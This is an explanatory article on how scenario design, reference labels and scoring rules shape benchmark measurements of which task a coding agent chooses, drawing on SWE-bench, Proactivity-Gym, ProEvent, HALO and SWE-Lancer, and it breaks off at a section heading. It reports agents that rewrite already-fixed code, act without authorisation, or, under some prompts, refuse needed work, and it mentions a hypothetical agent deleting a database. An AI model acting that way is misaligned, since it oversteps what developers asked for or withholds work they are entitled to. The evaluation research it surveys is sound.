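# How the quality of test scenarios affects measured task selection in coding agents

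## What does it mean to test which task a coding agent chooses?

A coding agent is a language model with tools to read and edit files, run commands and submit code changes, working over many steps. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the tools, prompts, memory and permissions. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, though people often use the names for the whole agent. Task completion means carrying out a job that someone else has already chosen and described. Task selection is the earlier step of deciding what to work on next, and it includes putting work off, asking a question and doing nothing. A test of task selection puts the agent in a constructed situation, called a scenario, and compares its choice with a reference action, which is the choice that the test's authors or annotators treat as right.

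For years a person typed each request, so there was little need to test which task a coding agent would choose. Products have since begun to shift that choice to the agent. Google (2025) gave its agent Jules a feature that scans a repository (a project's store of code) for TODO comments, drafts a plan for dealing with them and shows it to the developer. The developer starts or dismisses each suggestion, and according to Google's documentation page *Suggested Tasks*, Jules uses the dismissals to improve later suggestions. In *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions*, Smith (2026) described a prototype from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that responds to events in a project and can begin a bug fix without a prompt. A developer can dismiss a bad suggestion from Jules at a glance, but a bad choice by the prototype can lead to a code change that nobody wanted.

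The software around the model may also help choose the task. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the harness that works on a single task from the "system harness", an outer layer that turns larger goals into tasks and assigns them. They argue that coding benchmarks measure only the inner layer. Even within that layer, the choice of harness can change scores substantially. They list results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, that range from 58.0% to 79.8% on the same set of terminal tasks, depending on the harness. Those scores measure task completion, but the same caution applies to measuring task selection, because any score reflects both the model and the harness.

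### In SWE-bench, someone has already chosen the task

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the format that most coding benchmarks still follow. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a written bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

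For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the human fix. It writes a patch, a file of line-by-line edits. The graders apply the patch and run tests that the agent cannot see. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. Others, a median of 51 per task, check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work. A task counts as resolved only if all the tests pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

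Because of those filters, the agent avoids decisions that a developer with a backlog would have to make. The maintainers merged a fix for each issue, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether the issue is real or worth someone's time. It sees only one issue, so it has nothing to rank. An empty patch always fails, since at least one hidden test fails on the untouched code, so an agent isn't penalised for always editing something. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human annotators, is narrower still. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) put its share of faulty tasks at only 5 to 10%, but note that the screening favours clearly written issues with unambiguous solutions. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can fix a well-described bug, but almost no evidence about whether it would have picked the right bug. In *Measuring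 what matters with Jules*, Google contrasted such narrow tasks with open-ended goals, for which "no benchmarks currently exist".

### Three kinds of selection

Some benchmarks do score a choice, but they score quite different ones.

The narrowest kind of choice is among proposals for a single issue. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI built from paid freelance work, includes a "Manager" task of this kind, which *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The model reads a real issue and several independently written proposals, each with a restatement of the problem, a diagnosis and a suggested solution, and picks one. The pick is correct if it is the proposal that best matches what the project eventually merged. All the proposals may be workable, so the model has to weigh them against each other. But someone else has already decided that the issue should be addressed,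 so the model only chooses how.

Ranking competing tasks is a wider decision, because time and computing power used on one job are not available for another. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, a testbed of ten scenarios that each last seven to ten simulated days. One of its scores records whether the agent does urgent work first and defers what competes with it. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.1 out of 100 for finding and doing useful work but only 51.7% for this kind of prioritising, where every other model stayed below 20%. The two scores correlated weakly across runs (r = 0.31). Moving Claude Opus 5 from Claude Code to another harness, OpenClaw, raised its prioritising score by 21.1%. The scenarios cover research, shopping, business and other everyday work, and the main runs had the models' reasoning switched off, so the absolute scores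 are a poor guide to coding agents. The weak correlation is more likely to apply to them, and it is a reason not to infer that an agent selects tasks well from how well it completes them.

A coding agent also has to decide whether to act at all. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested this on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the human fix already applied and the agent given the now outdated issue. The right response was to leave the working code alone, though edits to tests and documentation did not count against the agent. With only the issue text as a prompt, the five models changed the code needlessly in 35 to 65% of cases. This is direct evidence about task selection in coding agents, but giving the agent an issue nudges it towards acting.

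### A rule for when to speak

What would the right choice be? The usual answer goes back to 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, wrote about LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an incoming email and decided whether to open the user's calendar unasked. Let $G$ stand for "the user wants this help" and $p$ for the probability of $G$ given the evidence. The program can act ($A$) or hold back ($\neg A$), the user may or may not want the help, and each of the four combinations has a utility $u$ between zero and one. The expected utility of acting is

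$$p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

and the expected utility of holding back is the same expression with $\neg A$ in place of $A$. Setting the two equal gives the probability at which the program should switch from one to the other:

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B+C}, \qquad B = u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G), \quad C = u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)$$

$B$ is the gain from helping when the user wants help, and $C$ is the loss from interrupting when the user does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $B$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.2. The program should act once it is more than 25% sure that the user wants help. If the user is deep in other work and $C$ rises to 0.6, the threshold rises to 50%. The right action can therefore change even if the evidence about what the user wants stays the same. Horvitz also added a third option, asking the user. Asking does less good than a correct action and less harm than a wrong one,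 so it tends to be the best choice at intermediate probabilities.

Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, adapted this at Google Labs to an agent that watches a software project continuously. Their rule is

$$a^* = \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{p(o \mid a, s_t, \mathcal{E}_t)}[U(o;\theta)] - \mathrm{Cost}_{\mathrm{int}}(s_t, a; \theta) \Big)$$

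The symbols have these meanings:

- $t$ is the moment of the decision, and $a^*$ is the best action at that moment.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible actions, and $a$ is any one of them. There are four: notify the developer, ask a question, draft something such as a patch or a review comment, or stay silent.
- $s_t$ is the developer's state: the open file, the branch, recent commits, the calendar, deadlines.
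- $\mathcal{E}_t$ is the stream of events since the last decision, from code, tickets, messages and servers.
- $o$ is an outcome that the developer could observe, and $p(o \mid a, s_t, \mathcal{E}_t)$ is its probability if the agent takes action $a$ in that state after those events.
- $U(o;\theta)$ is how useful the outcome is to this developer, and $\theta$ is what the agent has learned about the developer so far.
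- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- $\mathrm{Cost}_{\mathrm{int}}$ is the cost of breaking the developer's concentration with action $a$.
- argmax picks the action for which the whole expression is largest.

The agent should choose the action with the highest expected usefulness after subtracting the burden of interrupting. Silence is one of the possible actions, so when an agent finds a real problem and waits an hour to mention it, a test can mark that choice right or wrong. A false interruption is acting or speaking up when the reference action was silence, and a missed opportunity is staying silent when the reference action was to act.

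The rule is a proposal, and Bui and Evangelopoulos report no measurements with it. They also found no sign that today's products follow it. The public documentation of five deployed coding agents described no meaningful calculation of how disruptive an interruption would be and no explicit option to stay silent.

### One retiring interface, three right answers

Their worked example shows why a test of this judgement has to unfold over time. In it, a payment provider announces that in two weeks it will retire an old version of its programming interface, which a shop's software uses to take payments.

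At first the warning appears only in a release note. No test in the repository is failing, and the developer is busy with an unrelated incident. The reference action is for the agent to stay silent.

The second step adds evidence. The developer's current branch touches the checkout code, and a ticket in the team's current work cycle depends on the same interface. The automated builds start printing deprecation warnings, and the team confirms in a chat thread that it will migrate this week. The reference action is now to notify, and the agent should be able to cite the release note, the affected code, the ticket, the build warning and the thread. If the developer then asks the agent to take on routine migration work, drafting the change can become the right action. This last step tests initiative less than the first two because the agent now has an instruction.

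The retirement date is present throughout, but the evidence that it matters to this developer now changes. An agent that speaks at the first sign of trouble fails the first stage, and one that never speaks fails the second. The first label is the most open to argument, because two weeks is not long, a one-line notice takes little time to read, and plenty of developers would rather hear about a payment deadline on the first day. The equation can't settle the matter because nobody can observe $U$ or $\mathrm{Cost}_{\mathrm{int}}$ directly, so scenario writers weigh them by their own judgment and write down the result.

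### The parts of a scenario, and how each can fail

A decision point is a moment at which the test scores the agent's choice. *PM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents remember to do things later, has a simple version of this structure. It divides a simulated week into an ordered sequence of steps, and at each step the agent continues its current activity and decides whether a postponed action is due. A coding scenario needs more parts, and a flaw in any of them can spoil the score. The failures below are hypothetical and use the payment example.

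| Part of the scenario | What it fixes | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information given | What the agent can see or look up | The authors leave out the chat thread, then penalise the agent for not knowing that the team will migrate this week |
| Candidate actions | What the agent may do | The menu has no "ask a question", so an agent with a sensible doubt must interrupt or stay silent |
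| Reference action | Which choice counts as right | One annotator would want the warning on the first day, another would not, and the benchmark keeps only one label |
| Scoring rule | How much credit each choice earns | A draft in place of a notification earns the same zero as silence |
| Sampling frame | The pool of situations from which the authors draw scenarios | The authors draw only on moments when an alert fired, so an agent that always speaks looks wise |
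| Simulated surroundings | The repository, the clock, the tools and any simulated user | The simulated developer is never busy, so interrupting costs nothing |

Bui and Evangelopoulos address two of these. They propose drawing decision points from quiet intervals as well as alerts, and using a score, Insight Decision Quality, that allows partial credit for a reasonable second-best action.

Gloaguen and colleagues show how large such effects can be. They tested GPT-5.4 mini on the same 200 tasks with different prompts. Given only the issue text, the model correctly left the already fixed code untouched in 60.5% of cases. This fell to 36.5% when the prompt told it to edit the code, and rose to 88.5% when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first and abstain if there was nothing to fix. Removing the project's version history and the ready-made environment for running the code had a smaller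 effect, lowering the figure for the issue-only prompt from 60.5% to 52.5%.

They also tested the best-looking prompt, abstain-if-fixed, on 150 tasks with a faulty or incomplete fix, all of which still needed work. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 mini changed the code in only 6.4% of cases. On a benchmark containing only finished tasks, that passivity would have been scored as good judgement.

Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a chain: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim that rests on the metric. For the outdated issues, the phenomenon is knowing when to leave code alone, the task is an issue that someone has already resolved, the metric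 is the share of patches that change no working code, and the claim is that agents are biased towards action. A weakness at any link can undermine the claim, yet only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid in this sense.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides that evidence into kinds that apply easily to task selection. The scenarios should cover the whole ability, including how the agent ranks tasks and when it stays silent, not just the part that is easiest to grade. The scores should predict something outside the test, such as how often developers dismiss the agent's suggestions in real use, and should not simply track an unrelated skill, such as following a strict output format.

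A team that relies on a faulty score to choose an agent for unattended maintenance may get one that rewrites working code every night, or one that fails to act on a payment deadline. Teams can also use these scores to decide whether an agent is safe enough to start work without a person's approval, and a score that overstates the agent's restraint can lead them to remove a check it still needs. There may also be no outside standard that would reveal the error. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of safety evaluations, left out comparison with a known standard because no established one exists for the behaviours in question.

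## How is a choice scored, and how much does the scoring rule decide?

Even if every reference action in a test is correct, the benchmark still needs a rule for turning the agent's choices into a score. The rule determines how much credit a near miss gets and whether the agent gets any for correctly staying silent. Two teams using different rules can therefore publish different results from the same scenarios, labels and recorded behaviour.

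### Three metrics for coding agents

Bui and Evangelopoulos propose three metrics for coding agents that start work on their own. They call the agent's output an insight: a claim about what matters next to the developer, together with a decision to notify, ask a question, draft something or stay silent. Insight Decision Quality (IDQ) grades the decision:

$$\mathrm{IDQ}(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_{\mathrm{dec}}(a_t^{\pi}, a_t^{\star}, s_t)$$

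- $\pi$ is the policy under test, meaning the agent's way of choosing.
- $T$ is the number of decision points in the scenario, and $t$ is any one of them.
- $a_t^{\pi}$ is the agent's action at that point, and $a_t^{\star}$ is the reference action.
- $s_t$ is the state of the developer and the project.
- $S_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the credit for the decision, from 0 to 1.

The reference action earns full credit and a reasonable but weaker choice earns part of it. False interruptions, missed opportunities, the wrong type of action and bad timing bring penalties. Bui and Evangelopoulos give no values for the partial credit or the penalties. Because $S_{\mathrm{dec}}$ cannot fall below zero, a mistake can lose the agent at most the credit for one decision point. Interrupting a developer during an outage can lower the score as much as overlooking a security hole.

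The Context Grounding Score (CGS) checks the evidence behind whatever the agent chose to show:

$$\mathrm{CGS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\,:\,a_t^{\pi} \neq \text{silent}} f_t \cdot \frac{2P_tR_t}{P_t+R_t}$$

- $n$ is the number of decision points at which the agent did not stay silent, and the sum runs over those points only.
- $P_t$ is precision, the share of the facts cited by the agent that are on the annotators' list of supporting facts.
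- $R_t$ is recall, the share of that list that the agent cites.
- $f_t$ equals 1 if the cited facts support the factual claims in the agent's message, and 0 if they don't.

The fraction on the right is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, known as F1.

In the payment example, the annotators might list five facts: the release note, the affected code, the ticket, the build warning and the chat thread. An agent that cites three of them plus an unrelated log file has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, which gives a score of 0.67. If its message also claims that tests are failing, and nothing it cites supports that, the score for the message drops to zero. If an agent never sends a message, Bui and Evangelopoulos would report its CGS as not applicable.

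Learning Lift (LL) measures whether feedback improves later decisions:

$$\mathrm{LL} = \mathrm{IDQ}(\pi_{\mathrm{adapted}}) - \mathrm{IDQ}(\pi_{\mathrm{frozen}})$$

$\pi_{\mathrm{adapted}}$ is a version of the agent that may learn from the developer's earlier responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{frozen}}$ is one that may not. Both face the same later decision points. Bui and Evangelopoulos present no measured results for any of the three metrics, and they advise against combining the metrics into one number for ranking agents. For example, an agent with a high IDQ and a low CGS has good timing but justifies itself poorly, and a combined score would hide that.

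### Five decision points under different rules

A small invented case shows how much the missing values matter.

| Decision point | Reference action | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silent | Silent |
| 2 | Silent | Notify |
| 3 | Notify | Notify |
| 4 | Draft | Notify |
| 5 | Silent | Silent |

The agent matches the reference at three of the five points. At the second it interrupts when it should have stayed silent, and at the fourth it notifies the user of a problem when it should have drafted the fix. The next table shows its scores under several rules, alongside those of two policies that ignore the situation. The F1 column measures only whether the agent spoke when it should have, so notifying and drafting count the same.

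| Policy | Exact match | Half credit for notifying instead of drafting | False interruptions | Missed opportunities | F1 for speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.80 |
| Always silent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Always notify | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.57 |

Under exact matching, the agent scores $3/5$, the same as a program that does nothing, because silence is the right answer at three of the five points. If notifying instead of drafting earns partial credit $c$, the agent scores $(3+c)/5$ and leads the silent program by $c/5$. That lead depends entirely on $c$, which the benchmark's designers have to choose.

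Which of the two blanket policies ranks higher depends on the scoring rule. Constant silence scores 0.60 on exact matches, compared with 0.20 for constant notification. On F1, which gives no credit for correct silence, constant silence scores 0 and constant notification scores 0.57.

Learning Lift has the same weakness as the IDQ scores it compares. An agent might notify at every point until a developer dismisses one message, then never notify again. On five later points like these, its frozen version would score 0.20 and its adapted version 0.60. The lift of 0.40 would look like learning, although the agent had only stopped sending notifications.

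### Giving credit for silence

One remedy is to report the two kinds of error separately. *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) does this for agents that update a user's calendar from chat messages. Its false detection rate is the share of time steps calling for no change at which the agent changed the calendar. Its missed need rate is the share of steps calling for a change at which the agent did nothing. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a false detection rate of 96.5% and a missed need rate of 21.9%. A single accuracy figure would have depended heavily on the mix of steps. At these rates, the model would time its actions correctly about 71% of the time if nine steps in ten called for a change, but only about 11% of the time if one in ten did.

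Rates with similar names can have different denominators. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines its false-alarm rate as the share of the agent's interventions that were unwanted, whereas Li and colleagues divide the number of unwanted interventions by the number of quiet steps. The always-notify policy above has a rate of 60% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

Fu and colleagues worked with ProactiveBench, a set of recorded user activity from coding, writing and daily life. One model in their comparison, Qwen2-7B-Proactive, had a recall of 100%, a precision of 49.8% and an F1 of 66.5%. An agent that spoke at every single moment would score almost exactly the same on a test where half the moments called for help. To make the trade-off explicit, they put a price on each kind of error. Leaving aside a constant that rescales the result, the net benefit is

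$$TP - C_{FA}\,FP - C_{FN}\,FN$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the average numbers of useful interventions, false alarms and missed opportunities per time step, $C_{FA}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ is the cost of a miss. Using totals instead of averages, the agent in the worked example earns $2 - C_{FA}$ and the silent program earns $-2C_{FN}$. If misses cost nothing, the agent is better than silence only while one false alarm costs less than two useful interventions. This doesn't remove the judgement about values, but readers can at least see the prices and change them.

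Giving credit for silence changed which of two models scored higher in *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses by ten models to 400 constructed scenarios from everyday life, and they accepted silence where restraint was warranted. At 623 decision points that both models faced, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 28.9 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its rate of accepted interventions was 5.9 points higher, but its rate of accepted silence was 20.7 points lower, so its overall acceptance rate was 14.8 points lower. A benchmark that counted only accepted interventions would have ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro higher.

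A low rate of missed opportunities can mislead in the same way. The annotators found no cases where Qwen3.8-27B stayed silent when it should have helped, but they accepted only 55.1% of its responses. The model stayed silent in just 0.38% of cases, so it had hardly any chance to make that error. Pei and colleagues did not test coding agents in particular, and their scenarios don't show how often developers want help, but the same arithmetic applies to any test in which silence is sometimes right.

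Tasks can also be scored in pairs. *AgentAbstain* (2026) matches each task on which the agent should act with one on which it should hold back. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets 100% on one half and 0% on the other, which would average 50% if the halves were pooled. Paired accuracy counts a pair only if the agent gets both tasks right, so either policy scores zero. A coding benchmark could pair the payment warning on its first day with the same warning after the team has agreed to migrate.

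### Proactivity-Gym and the rule for priorities

The choice of what to do first is harder to score, because the agent has to weigh two pieces of work against each other. Proactivity-Gym (Oh et al., September 2026) scores this choice. It has 124 tasks across ten multi-day scenarios, few of which involve coding. Some of the tasks are on branches that a given run may never reach.

Each scenario comes with three versions of the user, called personas. The Reviewer wants to approve changes, the Planner allows preparation, and the Operator delegates specified actions outright. Oh and colleagues ran nine models in up to three harnesses each (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex), for a total of 23 model-harness configurations. Each configuration ran every scenario three times with each persona, which made 90 runs per configuration. A simulated user answered the agent's requests for approval.

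Every run receives four scores:

- Task Capability, from 0 to 100, averages rule-based checks of evidence, outputs and constraints with two quality ratings from judge models.
- Temporal Allocation records whether the agent put the urgent task first and deferred the other.
- Depth agreement is the share of tasks on which the agent went as far as the persona wanted, whether that meant preparing, suggesting or executing.
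- Judged trust is an average of ratings from 1 to 5, which judge models give from the user's point of view.

Temporal Allocation is the closest of the four to task selection. Each scenario has one window of time and two tasks that can't both fit in it. In a shopping scenario, for instance, the user has a 20-minute phone session on Tuesday morning. Reviewing the purchase of a monitor would take 10 minutes, and discussing its warranty would take 20. Orders close at noon, but the buyer can add the warranty at any time within 30 days. The agent should therefore review the purchase now and move the warranty discussion to Sunday's free session. The scenario doesn't list these two options, so the agent has to discover the conflict from the records.

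The score for a run $r$ is all or nothing:

$$\mathrm{TA}_r = \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{now}_r = 1 \wedge \mathrm{later}_r = 1]$$

The first condition holds if the agent selected the urgent task for immediate attention. It need not finish the task, and a proposal or a request for approval is enough. The second condition holds only if the agent explicitly deferred the other task. The judge models' instructions include the sentence "Silence is not a LATER decision." An agent that reviews the purchase and never mentions the warranty therefore scores zero, the same as one that chose the warranty first.

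The conditions had very different pass rates, as these selected results show.

| Model and harness | Chose the urgent task | Explicitly deferred the other | Did both (official score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 84.4% | 65.0% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.3% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 74.4% | 27.2% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 53.3% | 14.4% | 13.9% |
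| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, Claude Code | 58.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Average of all 23 configurations | 44.3% | 10.8% | 10.2% |

On average, agents chose the urgent task in about 44% of runs and explicitly deferred the other in about 11%. Nearly every run that deferred the other task also chose the urgent one, so the deferral requirement is the main reason the official score is low. If the rule had required only choosing the urgent task, the average score would have been more than four times as high.

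Oh and colleagues caution that a low score does not necessarily mean that the agent chose the wrong priority, because it may have failed to recognise the competing task or to defer it explicitly. They call the rule a starting point, and they keep the second condition because an agent can use computing power well only if it decides both what needs attention now and what can wait.

There is a good argument for the strict rule when a user relies on the agent to keep track of things. If the agent says nothing about the warranty, the user can't tell whether it postponed the matter deliberately or never noticed it. The argument is weaker for many software projects. If a coding agent repairs a broken build and leaves a refactoring ticket untouched, the ticket stays in the team's tracker whether or not the agent mentions it. The first column is therefore more relevant to a developer who wants to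 know whether an agent picks the right ticket, and the second to one who expects the agent to manage a backlog.

The treatment of silence also differs within the benchmark. In tasks where the right response is to do nothing, for example because the problem has already gone away, Task Capability gives credit for abstaining if the agent looked at the evidence first.

### How much the judge decides

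Two judge models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, decided whether each run met the two conditions, and Oh and colleagues averaged their verdicts. Both judges received the same records and instructions. Qwen marked the urgent choice as correct in 31% of runs, and Gemini did so in 57%. The table reports the average, 44%, although the judges disagreed about whether agents usually got priorities right.

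The two judges gave the same verdict on the urgent choice in 73.3% of runs. Based on these figures, Gemini was more lenient, accepting almost every choice that Qwen accepted, plus those in roughly another quarter of all runs. The instructions leave room for this difference because a "substantive proposal" counts as selecting a task but a factual answer about it does not, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

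On the joint decision the judges agreed in 89.7% of runs, which sounds much better. Most runs failed, however, and two judges who fail nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Qwen gave credit to 12.5% of runs and Gemini to 7.9%. Giving credit at random at those rates would produce agreement about 82% of the time, so kappa is only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These figures imply that about 5% of runs received credit from both judges and another 10% from only one.

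The disagreement affects the agents' scores more than their ranking. After averaging by configuration, the two judges' scores for Temporal Allocation had a rank correlation of 0.95. It is therefore safer to claim that one agent prioritises better than another than to claim that agents get priorities right 10% of the time.

Judge models can also agree with each other while measuring the wrong thing. Their trust ratings correlated strongly with Task Capability (r = 0.70) but only weakly with whether the agent had respected the user's wishes about how far to go (r = 0.23). A judge that rewards competent work may miss that nobody authorised it, which is a serious fault in a test of whether an agent should have acted at all.

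### The harness and the scenario

Moving Claude Opus 5 from Claude Code to OpenClaw raised its Temporal Allocation from 41% to 62%. Its runs met each condition more often, with the share making the right urgent choice rising by 11 points and the share with an explicit deferral rising by 21. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better in OpenClaw, scoring 25.6% against 10.0% in Codex. But Gemma 4 12B scored 2.8% in Claude Code and zero in OpenClaw, and Claude Opus 5's depth agreement fell from 54.3% to 50.5% with the move. The experiment swapped whole harnesses, so it cannot show which feature made the difference. A single prioritising score for Claude Opus 5 would hide the 21-point gap between its two harnesses, which is wider than the 16-point gap between its Claude Code result and that of GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw.

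More reasoning helped less than changing the harness. When Oh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Temporal Allocation rose from 10.0% with reasoning off to 17.2% at the highest reasoning setting, but it peaked at the medium setting.

Scores also varied widely between scenarios. Averaged over all 23 configurations, Task Capability ranged from 32.5 in the hardest scenario to 58.3 in the easiest, and depth agreement ranged from 28.1% to 62.8%. Depth agreement varied more between scenarios than between configurations, where the best and worst differed by 19 points. Temporal Allocation never averaged more than about 20% in any scenario, so one unusual scenario can't explain its low scores. Still, each scenario has one decision window, so the whole score is based on ten different choices. Each configuration faced each choice nine times, so its 90 runs are not 90 independent pieces of evidence.

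### Does the order of the agents survive a new rule?

Changing the scoring rule can change scores substantially even when the agents' behaviour stays the same. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) collected 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks of task completion, rescored stored results, and found that measured performance can depend heavily on how a benchmark combines its checks. If an agent has to pass every check on a task, its success rate can be close to zero even though it passed many of them. Scores also depend on the size of the unit being scored. In ProEvent, DeepSeek-R1 got 57.7% of individual events right but only 27.2% of complete timetables, because one wrong event makes the whole timetable count as wrong.

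The scoring rule can greatly change the size of a lead without changing the ranking. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026), a judge model graded the same recorded runs of two web agents under two different questions. Claude led Qwen by 8.33 points with one question and by 1.33 with the other. A buyer deciding whether to pay more for Claude would read those two results very differently.

Proactivity-Gym shows the same effect when agents choose between tasks, and there the scoring rule also changes how some models rank. Its official score covers whether the agent says what will wait, as well as whether it picks the urgent task. In OpenClaw, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 37 points on the official score, but by 10 points if only the urgent choice counts. In Claude Code, Qwen 3.5 27B picked the urgent task more often than Claude Sonnet 5 (58.9% against 53.3%), but its official score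 is less than half of Sonnet's.

The clearest reordering among coding agents comes from benchmarks of task completion. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks in which agents make existing software run faster. Eight submissions appear on the public leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and the official rankings disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so their scoring rules may not fully explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues therefore kept SWE-fficiency's results and changed only the scoring, by capping the penalty for poor results, and six of the eight submissions changed rank.

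They traced the problem to SWE-fficiency's heavy weighting of tasks with little speed-up. A submission's ten worst tasks, out of 498, could carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. A test of task selection could have the same problem if it set very large penalties for a few disastrous choices, such as deleting a database nobody asked the agent to touch. Insight Decision Quality avoids this because each decision counts for at most one point, but that cap also means it cannot score deleting the database as worse than sending a needless message.

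## Who decides which choice was right?

A scoring rule compares the agent's choice with a reference action that somebody has to supply. Benchmark designers can look up what a project's maintainers chose, infer from bug records what a team was working towards, or ask annotators to judge each situation. If the reference is poor, an agent can lose points for a sensible choice.

### What the maintainers chose

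In the Manager tasks of SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in 2025, the proposal that counts as correct is the one the project chose. The public set has 265 of these tasks. According to Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, the guide to a public version of the benchmark, they all come from the open-source repository of one company, Expensify.

Each task has the price of the original freelance job, for a total of $264,500. Tan and colleagues therefore report both the share of tasks on which a model picked the right proposal and the share of the total money attached to those tasks. They compared GPT-5 with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and SWE-Manager-8B, which they made by training Qwen3-8B on maintainers' past choices.

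| System | Correct picks | Share of tasks | Money earned | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Manager-8B | 141 | 53.2% | $152,750 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5 with access to the code | 125 | 47.2% | $143,750 | 54.3% |
| GPT-5 | 117 | 44.2% | $99,875 | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 34.7% | $105,750 | 40.0% |

Without access to the code, GPT-5 made 25 more correct picks than Qwen3-8B but earned $5,875 less. Its correct picks were worth about $854 on average, against $1,149 for Qwen3-8B. When GPT-5 could read the code, it made only eight more correct picks but earned almost $44,000 more. A few expensive tasks can change earnings this much, and the published percentages imply that only 21 of the 265 tasks were in the top price band, $2,000 and above.

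A job's price may reflect how hard or urgent the issue was, but it doesn't measure how much worse the rejected proposals were. For a team that wants to know whether a model chooses as maintainers do, the unweighted share of tasks it gets right is the better figure.

That share should also be compared with random guessing, which would get at most about 27% right overall, with some tasks offering two proposals and others six or more. Qwen3-8B is not far above that. On the 61 tasks with three proposals, it got 18 right, while guessing would average about 20. SWE-Manager-8B's accuracy fell from 74% with two proposals to 39% with six or more. Issues that attract many proposals may be harder in other ways too, but a benchmark's scores can look better simply because it shows fewer rival proposals.

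### The reasons they gave

To find out why maintainers choose as they do, Tan and colleagues collected 2,852 issues with cash bounties from open-source projects, along with 7,500 proposals. They studied a sample of 339 issues in detail, and two of the researchers independently recorded the main reason behind each choice.

| Main reason | Share of cases | What the maintainer preferred |
|---|---|---|
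| Risk and safety | 42.8% | Usually a small change that is easy to check and unlikely to break anything |
| Depth of the fix | 29.2% | A repair of the underlying cause, or of a whole pattern of failures |
| Maintainability | 16.2% | A change that fits the project's existing code or is easy to extend |
| Other | 11.8% | A better match with the product's design, or faster delivery |

The two most common reasons often conflict, because a small patch is safer in the short term but a deeper repair may prevent later bugs. Maintainers chose between them case by case, so an agent can't do well by always picking the smallest change.

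In 80.5% of the threads, discussion helped shape the plan before the project chose a direction. Maintainers narrowed its scope, rejected risky steps or borrowed a point from a rival proposal. The benchmark credits the winning proposal's original text, although the maintainer may have approved an amended version.

Tan and colleagues kept an issue only if it had at least two complete proposals, they could match one of them to the person who was paid, and the reviewer had given a clear reason for the choice. The last condition makes reasons easier to study, but it also means the study can't show how often maintainers choose without any reason they could state.

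The filter affected the study and SWE-Manager-8B's training data, but not which 265 tasks are in the benchmark, so it didn't inflate the scores above by making the test set easier. Applying it to a benchmark's test tasks would probably change their difficulty, but the direction is hard to predict. A maintainer who finds two proposals equally good may pick one without comment. Dropping those threads would remove cases with no real right answer, which should raise scores. But a maintainer may also say nothing because one proposal is obviously the best, and dropping those threads would remove easy cases, which should lower scores.

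The rule about complete proposals removes weak rivals that a model could easily reject, but it may also leave fewer proposals to choose from. The filtered corpus has 2.63 proposals per issue, while the benchmark has at least 4.2. Designers who use such a filter could score the discarded threads separately and publish the difference.

### What a bug history implies

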